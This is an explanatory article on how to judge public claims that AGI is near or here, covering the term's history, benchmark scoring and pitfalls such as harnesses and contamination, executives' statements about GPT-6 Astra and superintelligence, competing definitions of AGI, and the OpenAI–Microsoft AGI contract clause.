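# Judging claims of progress toward AGI: public statements and standardised cognitive tests

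## What an AGI claim is and how AI systems are tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, but researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. Companies and researchers still say in posts, in interviews and at launch events that AGI is near or has already arrived, and they often support these claims with scores from standard tests. The credibility of such a claim depends on what the speaker meant by AGI and where the score came from.

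On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched a model named GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, a non-profit that publishes a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the same model scored 62.7% with one set of supporting software and 99.9% with another. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended his press briefing by welcoming reporters to the AGI era, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

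### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races prepared for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would let a state build up its forces within days, with no human workers to tire or refuse. In keeping with that concern, he defined AGI as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious.

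The term spread from a separate suggestion by Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for Ben Goertzel. In 2002 "or so", as Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI and had no good title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel asked friends for ideas, and Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI" already had a technical meaning in philosophy, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed to him an insult to the people who had built chess champions. Legg later co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues' *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which dates his suggestion to 2001 and adds that he did not know of Gubrud's paper.

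Gubrud cared whether a machine could take a person's place at work, but the book's editors cared whether it could learn something new. In their definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, an AGI has some self-understanding and self-control, solves varied problems in varied contexts, and learns to solve problems that it did not know about when it was built. Burnell and colleagues also quote Gubrud, but they leave out the words "industrial or military", which makes his definition read as more abstract than it was. People still dispute the meaning of AGI because "general" and "intelligence" are both loose terms. Goertzel concedes that no real system is completely general, and he mentions a paper, co-written by Legg, that collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

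### The systems under test

Most of the systems that attract AGI claims today are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and computes which small piece of text is likely to come next. It adds that piece and repeats the process to build up an answer, an essay or a command to another program. The model's knowledge comes from training, in which the developer adjusts billions of internal numbers until the program predicts an enormous body of text well. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Many models now handle images too. The most capable models at a given date are called frontier models.

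Since late 2024, the leading models have also worked through problems at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the effect on the foundation's first test, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. For years, developers had made models larger and trained them on more text, but scores barely changed. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned before answering, were the first language-model systems to make substantial progress. One result is a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much computation a model uses before it answers. ARC Prize tested Astra at six such settings, from "none" to "max". With the same supporting software, the scores differed by tens of points.

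### From a task to a percentage

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI systems. GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, is a simple example. The tester turns each question into a prompt, the text the model receives, and adds an instruction such as "give your answer as a single letter". The tester then sends the prompt to the model over the internet, usually through the paid connection that the developer offers to programmers. The model returns text that often includes a page of working. A grading program finds the letter, compares it with the answer key and marks the question right or wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers.

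Testers make a choice at every point in that sequence. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* sorts these choices into benchmark setup (such as the wording of the prompt and the method of grading) and model access (such as which company's servers the tester calls), and warns that they make any two scores hard to compare. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that even for GPQA's best-known subset, widely used testing libraries word the prompt differently and set a different "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is. Two testers can therefore publish different scores for the same model without either making a mistake. Scores also vary by chance, and Burnell and colleagues note that a model given the same task several times can produce wildly different results, especially when the task has many steps.

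In newer tests the model acts, so grading takes more than marking answers right or wrong. ARC-AGI-3, the test on which Astra received its two scores, consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. At each turn the model sees the grid and chooses one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. It receives no instructions and has to work out how to win. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system that plays these games, explains that the grader compares the number of actions the model took to finish each level with the number people needed on their first try. If the model took more, its credit for the level is the square of people's actions divided by its own. A model that takes 100 actions where people took 10 therefore earns 1% of the credit, rather than the 10% that a simple ratio would give. Later levels count more than early ones, and the final score is the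 average over all games. Astra's 62.7% is thus not the share of games it won, since a model could finish every level and still score very low if it took many more actions than people did.

GPQA and ARC-AGI-3 also differ in purpose. A good result on GPQA reflects knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology and the ability to use it. ARC-AGI-3 is designed without language, numbers or cultural symbols, to measure how a system copes with something new. A cognitive benchmark is a test built to measure a named mental ability, such as memory or attention. Tests of this kind bear most directly on a claim about general intelligence.

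### Vocabulary for reading a score

The supporting software that differed between Astra's two results is called a harness. It sets which tools the model may use, what the model remembers between steps, and how the software shortens overlong conversations. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with the harness's effect to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator.

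Contamination means that a model's training text included test tasks or their answers. A contaminated score may reflect memory rather than reasoning. Many good benchmarks are entirely public, which makes this a real risk. The usual defence is a held-out test set, which contains tasks that the test maker keeps private. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 55 private ones for its competition. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning that ARC Prize does not publish them but commercial models receive them during official testing. Both of Astra's results come from the semi-private games.

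A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so high that it no longer separates them. GPQA is already saturated. In the results table on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0% on the GPQA subset, and a difference of a point or two at that level is weak evidence of which model is better. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a test to a sensor, which is sensitive only within a certain range. Below or above that range, very different models look alike. Benchmarks are saturating quickly. In a podcast that Epoch AI published as *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker says that most benchmarks last months and the really good ones a year or two. ARC-AGI-3 was still far from saturated in March 2026, when frontier models scored below 1%.

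A percentage alone also does not show how well people would do. For that, a tester needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not picked for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it, so people who gave up on a level do not count towards that level's baseline.

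### Who makes the claims and who makes the tests

OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta are developers, meaning that they build AI models and sell or release them. They also make most of the public statements about AGI and test their own models. A score that a developer measures and publishes for its own model is self-reported, while a verified score comes from another organisation working under published rules.

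The tests mostly come from smaller organisations. The software entrepreneur Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet set up the ARC Prize Foundation, which writes the ARC-AGI series and pays prizes for progress on it. Epoch AI, a research institute, wrote FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, helped to create Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-level questions from many academic fields. Outside evaluators mainly measure other people's models. METR, another non-profit, estimates the length of tasks an AI system can complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The company Artificial Analysis runs many benchmarks on each major model and combines the results into a single index.

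In practice the roles overlap. Epoch AI runs other people's benchmarks as well as its own, and publishes its task definitions so that others can see what it did. It also built a coding benchmark with METR. ARC Prize wrote the games, tested Astra on them and supplied a favourable quotation for OpenAI's launch page. Burnell and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind, which is itself trying to build AGI, when they proposed their method for measuring progress toward it. These overlaps don't make a result wrong, but they explain why Burnell and colleagues themselves want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

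### Forecast, declaration and measurement

A forecast is a statement about the future, such as that some company will build AGI by 2030, so no current test score can settle it. A reader can immediately check whether the forecaster gave a date and said what would count as AGI. A forecast that lacks either one can never turn out wrong.

A declaration is a statement that AGI exists now. Brockman's statement was one, though Axios presents it as his personal belief, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials. A declaration can be judged immediately, but only against a definition of AGI. Without one, two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

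A measured result is only the score that a particular model got on a particular test, with a particular harness and reasoning effort. Other people can try to repeat it, which they can't do with a forecast or a declaration, but it covers nothing beyond the test. ARC Prize reported the 99.9% score and wrote in the same post that it was not claiming Astra to be AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world.

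Much confusion comes from treating one of these statements as another. Some people extrapolate from past scores and present the result as a measurement, although it assumes that the trend will hold. Readers may also take a near-perfect score as proof of AGI because the two are mentioned together. Other rows in the same table can help put such a score in context. On the launch page where OpenAI listed 99.9% for ARC-AGI-3, it also listed 61.2 for Astra on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The index result alone would give readers little reason to think that the new era began with Astra.

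### The order of the steps

Judging a public statement takes several steps, and their order matters because an exact score is useless if nobody has settled what it was supposed to show. A reader who relies on published figures rather than running tests still has to ask how others carried out each step.

1. Read the claim: who made it, in what words, and whether it is a forecast, a declaration or a measured result.
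2. Fix a definition of AGI that a system could fail to meet.
3. Decide which mental abilities that definition requires.
4. Write or find tasks for those abilities that the system has not seen before.
5. Give the same tasks to people under the same conditions, and decide how to combine the scores.
6. Run the system, and record the exact model, the harness and the reasoning effort.
7. Check the figures that the company published against those that outsiders measured.
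8. Decide how far the result supports the claim as the speaker originally worded it.

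## Reading a public claim that AGI is near or here

Readers usually see a claim about AGI as a headline or a single quoted line, without the surrounding text. They can recover most of the missing context by asking six questions.

1. Who is speaking? A company president who gives a personal opinion has not committed the company to it.
2. What exactly does the speaker assert? "We have built AGI" and "people may later say that it began here" are very different statements.
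3. By what definition of AGI?
4. On what evidence? It has to bear on that definition, however impressive it is in other ways.
5. What result would refute the claim? If the speaker would accept none, no test can help.
6. What does the speaker gain if people believe it? An interest is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman's statement of 3 September 2026 is a good case to practise on, because many reporters covered the briefing and wrote down different parts of it. Headlines used his closing line, which was a stronger claim than most of what he said before it.

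Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* gives the fuller wording, quoting The Verge. Brockman predicted that people looking back in a few years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added that "it might be about this model". He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack reproduced in Siegler's (2026) *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

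Press reports blurred these distinctions in both directions. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed to OpenAI the view that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* stated that OpenAI never made the claim. That is accurate about the launch page but leaves out what OpenAI's president told reporters.

Brockman did not define AGI. OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of purpose, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had told a podcast days before the launch that AGI was "at best" a very poorly defined term, and that he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports both Altman's remark and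 the evidence Brockman offered. Brockman said that models like Astra were solving mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for 100 years, and that people could use the same models to speed up the economy and to help in their personal lives.

That is evidence of range, but the Charter's standard is that the system does better than people at most paid work. Two of the tests on OpenAI's launch page come fairly close to measuring this. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of business workflows with many steps. Both were the highest scores listed for those tests, but only AI models were listed, so a reader can't tell how people would have done.

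OpenAI's own test, GDPval, comes closer still, with tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) points out that OpenAI left it out of both the launch announcement and the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. Tech Trenches is a hostile commentator, but it concludes carefully that a high score would not have proved AGI, because GDPval consists of one-off tasks rather than whole jobs, and that the omission does not disprove the claim. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on Artificial Analysis's version of the test, Astra ranked well below the place OpenAI's previous model had held.

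Only some of Brockman's statements can be tested. Someone could refute his claim that Astra meets the Charter's definition by showing that people still do better at most paid work, though this would be expensive. But nobody can refute a statement that treats AGI as a feeling, as Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* observed, so the hedges that make Brockman sound modest also make his claim untestable.

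Brockman's interest in making the claim is easier to establish. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* cites the Financial Times, which described the launch as an attempt to retake the technical lead from a rival before a planned stock market listing. OpenAI was then valued at $852 billion. The same article says that Brockman may well be right, and that the ARC-AGI-3 result gives him more support than such claims usually have. Both points are fair. But with so much money at stake, a reader should want evidence that matches the definition, and the evidence available at the launch didn't match it.

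### Other speakers, other motives

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra. A few days after the launch, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported a post on X in which Huang made that claim and mentioned that another 400,000 chips were coming online. The Entrepreneur contributor, an engineer with his own AI product to sell, accuses Huang of declaring victory whenever Nvidia needs the market to believe it, but that is a guess about Huang's motives. A more useful objection is that Huang had already called AGI achieved in March, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* notes. AGI could not have arrived in September if it already existed in March, unless he had changed what he meant by the word.

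Some speakers want influence more than sales. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told The Wall Street Journal Magazine in October 2026 that AGI could arrive within two or three years, by 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) compares this with his earlier estimates of five to ten years, given in December 2025, and around 2030 or possibly sooner, given in May 2026. He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology seriously.

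Even so, Hassabis's forecast does better on the six questions than Brockman's declaration, because it has a date. He has also listed what today's systems lack, including the ability to keep learning from experience, dependable memory and consistent reasoning. If those gaps are still open at the end of 2029, he was wrong. But he keeps revising his forecast. The range he gave in December 2025 began in late 2030, after his present range ends, so at least one of the two must be wrong. A reader who quotes him should give the date of the quotation.

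A prediction of AGI needs a clear test as well as a date. Marcus (2025), in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, recalls Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any individual person before the end of 2025, and counts it among the predictions that failed. It probably did fail as most people would have understood it. But Musk named no test of being smarter than a person, so an admirer could cite exam scores and say he was right.

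The same questions apply to Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. In that essay he wrote that AGI "is not coming soon", but he gave no date for "soon". His reputation depends on the sceptical case much as Huang's sales depend on the optimistic one. He defines AGI as AI with the breadth and resourcefulness of human intelligence, which is no easier to test than Musk's definition.

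### Superintelligence in November 2026

By late November 2026, some of the most prominent speakers were claiming superintelligence rather than AGI. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Two days later, Musk replied to a joke about the announcement on X, writing that superintelligence had arrived and "Welcome to the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technology beyond recognition. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no model and presented no specific evidence. The article calls this superintelligence "unequivocal" in its headline and "undeniable" in its text, so his exact wording is best checked in the original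 post.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, offered a refutation of Musk's claim. He asked, in effect, why no car could yet drive itself anywhere, in any conditions, if this was superintelligence. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. The example was pointed because Musk heads a car company, and observers can at least check it. But it assumes that superintelligence includes physical skill, which Musk never said. Neither man had defined superintelligence, so each could still believe he was right.

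On the same day, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving". According to News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), he reasoned that if AI could help to solve a problem as hard as this one, its main remaining limits were specialised knowledge, technical infrastructure and experimentation. He said AI might soon carry out AI research by itself and become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself. News defines superintelligence as AI that could outperform the best people in virtually every field. Wang had one result in one field, and his argument extends it to all the others. The argument may be sound. Similar results in biology or engineering would support it, while a long run of successes in mathematics alone would count against it. "Is arriving" doesn't commit him to a date, and the only period he names is the coming year, when he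 says human decisions will matter a great deal.

A simple sales motive explains these two posts less well than it explains Huang's, because both men were praising a competitor's model. Still, news of a leap at one laboratory helps all the laboratories justify their spending.

### Why researchers asked for measurement

In March 2026, months before these autumn statements, Burnell and colleagues argued in a Google DeepMind paper that the lack of a clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI "fuels subjective claims", makes progress hard to track and risks hindering responsible governance. The cases above support all three points.

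Brockman's briefing plainly makes subjective claims. Tracking progress is hard because companies use different criteria for AGI. OpenAI's Charter defines it in terms of economically valuable work, whereas Burnell and colleagues describe it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. An AI could outperform people at most office jobs and still be unable to learn a new skill from a week's practice. OpenAI could then announce AGI and DeepMind deny it without disagreeing about any fact. A single company may also use more than one criterion. Tech Trenches counts three at OpenAI: the Charter's, a profit threshold that journalists reported from its old contract with Microsoft, and Brockman's personal judgement.

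Conflicting claims about AGI make governance harder because officials have to act on some estimate. Burnell and colleagues say that people often both overhype and underestimate the capabilities of today's AI tools, and that policymakers struggle to write good rules without evidence. Even the estimates of Hassabis, who leads the company where the paper was written, show the problem. A ministry that relied on his December 2025 estimate would have expected to have until the 2030s to prepare, but his estimate ten months later would have left it two or three years. A ministry that listened to Marcus might have put the subject aside altogether. Neither man published a measurement that officials could have used to choose between their views.

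Burnell and colleagues wanted repeatable tests of separate mental abilities, with people's results on the same tasks for comparison. They said good tests existed for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but there were large gaps for attention, learning, social understanding and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

### What informal reports can do

Those gaps are one reason not to dismiss posts and anecdotes. Informal reports arrive early, outsiders can sometimes check them within days, and they describe abilities that no test yet measures.

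Alpöge's announcement did all of this. He posted a four-page note on his website together with the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of an argument. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. This time the author was an established number theorist, and anyone with enough computing power could run the check. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, expected the review to take weeks, but two organisations that develop and use Lean certified the proof in about a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

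The checkers had to establish whether the 17 million lines of code contained a valid proof and whether the theorem it proved was really the Riemann hypothesis. Software could decide the first question, but only people could decide the second, because Lean checks the proof of whatever statement the author has written down. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein worked on both. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the result depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. He also explained why the formal statements match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, and he published his scripts so that others could repeat the work.

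Alpöge had an obvious interest in the outcome. Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* noted that Anthropic had begun trading on the stock market the day before. He called the timing "horrible" and denied the cynical reading of it. Because Lean checked the proof, readers don't have to take his word that it is valid. But Lean can't confirm who found a proof, and the statement that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end is Alpöge's own account. He also concedes that he is not yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out. This matters for AGI because a claim about the model's ability depends on how much of the work the model did.

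An ordinary benchmark could not have produced this evidence, because a benchmark needs an answer key and nobody had the answer. The episode also shows what makes an informal report useful. Alpöge made an exact claim and released the code, so critics could have proved him wrong by showing that the code did not compile, contained a hidden assumption or proved a different theorem. Musk's post two days later contained no exact claim and came with nothing that critics could check.

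Users' complaints are much weaker evidence, but they can help test writers decide what to test next. In late November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and its researcher Noam Brown wrote that the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". He didn't name the domains, which leaves the claim nearly empty, since a pocket calculator also surpasses everyone in one domain. The blogger thezvi collected reactions in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and found most of them negative. In his summary, the model solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted. He also found the leading models tied at 62 on Artificial Analysis's combined index, once he set aside the most expensive setting of Anthropic's model. That tie gives no sign of the problem users described. People who post about a model are not a fair sample of its users, however, so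 the reactions can't show how common the fault is.

### When the score is the post

Measurement was meant to replace loose talk, but people now repeat scores, like quotations, without their context. OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the opening paragraph of its launch page and disclosed in a footnote that the model ran with OpenAI's own harness, which "changes two settings". Business Standard thinks the figure needs that caveat whenever it is quoted, because the same model scored 62.7% under the standard test.

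Few writers manage that. The Next Web's article challenges OpenAI strongly on safety, but it says Astra reached "human parity" on the benchmark and doesn't mention the lower score. The Entrepreneur contributor lists the 99.9% among numbers he calls genuinely striking, several paragraphs before he explains what a harness is and why it can change a result. Tech Trenches makes the opposite mistake by treating the figure as OpenAI's own, although ARC Prize measured and published it.

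Franzen compares two scores that are misleading on their own. In August 2026 Nvidia reported a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which looks slightly better than Astra's. But Nvidia's system played the public games, which any developer can study in advance, while Astra played the semi-private ones.

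## Choosing a definition that can be tested

When a speaker claims AGI without defining it, as Brockman did, the reader has to choose a definition before testing the claim. If the speaker's organisation has published one, that is the fairest to use. The definition must also be one that a system could fail. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares the main candidates and states: "A definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed." A reader can therefore assess a definition by asking what observation would show whether a system meets it, and who could make that observation.

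### Doing most paid work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. To check this, an assessor would compare the system with human workers, occupation by occupation. The assessor must first decide whether "most" means most occupations, most hours or most wages, how much supervision the system may have, and whether doing a job slightly worse at a tenth of the price counts as outperforming. Each decision can change the result. Aguilera Briones lists occupations, quality, supervision, cost and time as points that the Charter leaves open.

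It is also unclear whether the definition in OpenAI's Charter covers physical work. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) infer from the closure of OpenAI's robotics division in 2021 that the company did not mean to include it. They also object that the Charter seems to require deployment. If a system could do a lawyer's work but the law barred it from doing so, an assessor would not know whether to count that work.

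Economic value is an indirect sign of mental ability. An employer may replace a worker with software simply because the software is cheap, and some human abilities earn no wage. ARC Prize considers automating most paid work a useful goal but rejects it as a definition of AGI.

OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which does not specify what an assessor should compare. In April 2026 Altman published new principles for the company that put less weight on AGI than the Charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

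### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. The grid has five levels above Level 0, which is for ordinary software.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example, as the authors judged in 2023 |
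|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
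| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so an assessor would compare a system's English prose with that of fluent, literate adults. To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most mental tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think that Level 2 best matches what most people have meant by AGI, and they put the definition in OpenAI's Charter at Level 4. If they are right, and Brockman meant AGI as his company defines it, his claim was much bolder than the usual sense of the word would suggest.

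An assessor can rule out a rating fairly easily by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Confirming a rating is harder, because Morris and colleagues did not write a benchmark and declined to say what share of tasks a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high, though probably below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too.

The grid also has only two columns. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that this makes generality all or nothing, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades generality in steps, one of which is mastery of most human cognitive domains.

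The Levels paper rates autonomy on a separate scale, so Morris and colleagues could count a system as AGI even if it acts only when asked. The Charter, however, requires AGI systems to be "highly autonomous".

### Learning as efficiently as a person

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, and could probably learn much else in the same way. A developer can give a program the same skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

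Chollet's formal version has two phases. In training, the system sees examples of a task, gets feedback and produces a "skill program", a frozen copy of what it has learned to do. In evaluation, the tester runs that program on new situations. The measure compares the resulting skill with the knowledge the system started with, the practice it had, and how far the new situations differ from that practice. By this measure, if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same score at a new game, but one needs ten practice rounds and the other ten thousand, the one that needs ten is more intelligent. Chollet intended this as a definition researchers could use, not as the only correct one.

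The result is a scale with no threshold for AGI. ARC Prize now supplies one by defining AGI as a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans". Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), states Chollet's idea without the human comparison, as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently and solve problems the system was not designed or trained for.

ARC Prize reported that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. It did not claim that the model was AGI, although the result, read literally, looks like human learning efficiency. That caution seems right. Chollet's measure always applies to a stated range of tasks, and the games cover a small part of what people learn. Counting actions within a game also leaves out what the model learned in training, which Chollet wanted testers to take into account. Because the games are new to the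 model, training can't simply supply the answers, but it can still supply a great deal of relevant skill.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion" can be reduced to it.

### Matching a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides human thinking into ten broad abilities, drawn from a long-established theory in psychology, and gives each one 10% of the total score. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

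"A Definition of AGI" proposes a clear test, and its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a critic whose own essay offered none. The paper measures mental abilities and does not claim to predict automation, so a system could score 100% and still not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

Anyone can do the assessment by hand with the best tests available at the time, but two assessors who pick different tests may get different totals. Aguilera Briones raises a more basic problem, which is that a test psychologists have validated on people may not measure the same ability in a machine.

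| Definition | What would settle it | Who could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Comparisons with workers across the economy | Labour economists, with access to the system and to employers | No rule for what "most" counts, and wages are an indirect sign of ability |
| Morris and colleagues: a level of performance across most mental tasks | Results on a broad set of tasks, against skilled adults | An independent testing body, once somebody has written the benchmark | No agreed tasks and no pass mark |
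| Chollet and ARC Prize: learns as efficiently as people | The practice that a system and people each need on new tasks | Anyone with unseen tasks and human volunteers | A narrow set of tasks may stand in for all learning |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult | A score of 100% across ten abilities | Anyone, by hand | The choice of tests affects the score, and human tests may not suit machines |

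Aguilera Briones graded each approach as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether it yields a usable test, requires breadth, has a clear position on autonomy, names an exact comparison group and stays stable over time. The Charter got "partial" on all five. The approaches of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues did best on testing, breadth and the comparison group. Aguilera Briones was the only grader and calls in the preprint for independent raters to repeat the exercise.

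### One system, four verdicts

Imagine a system called Clerk. Working alone, it beats experienced people at jobs that account for 60% of all wages. It at least matches the median skilled adult on 90% of a wide range of mental tasks. It earns full marks on nine of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list, but lacks the tenth, storing new long-term memories. It also needs ten times as much practice as a person to learn an unfamiliar game.

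Clerk is AGI under the Charter if the assessor measures "most" by wages. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, it scores 90% and is not AGI. It is not AGI under ARC Prize's definition either, because it learns too slowly. Its performance is Competent on the Levels grid, but the general column includes learning new skills, and Morris and colleagues left open whether a system must pass every task of that kind, so assessors could disagree about whether Clerk is a Competent AGI.

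More testing would not get the assessors to agree, so someone who is free to choose the definition of AGI afterwards can nearly always find one that makes their claim true.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, a commercial agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on the meaning of "AGI". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement through the companies' public statements. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's Charter, and it was too vague to decide who owned what.

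According to a December 2024 report in The Information, a technology news site, the companies later settled on a more concrete definition in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Accountants could come much closer to applying that test than the Charter's, although people could still argue about forecasts because it says "able to generate". But the test measures commercial success, so a popular chatbot with plenty of advertising might pass it without any new mental ability, and a brilliant system that cost too much to run would fail.

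On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. OpenAI's revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or after 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would also keep its exclusive rights only until AGI, though it could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 either way. Because exclusivity was at stake, OpenAI had a reason to want an early verdict and Microsoft a late one, so an outside panel made sense. But the announcement did not name the panel's members or give criteria for its decision.

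OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it remained the same. New terms, which both companies published on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026), removed most of the need for either. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but loses exclusivity, and it stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Associated Press's *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share in a fresh step* (2026) treated the change as a further loosening of the alliance.

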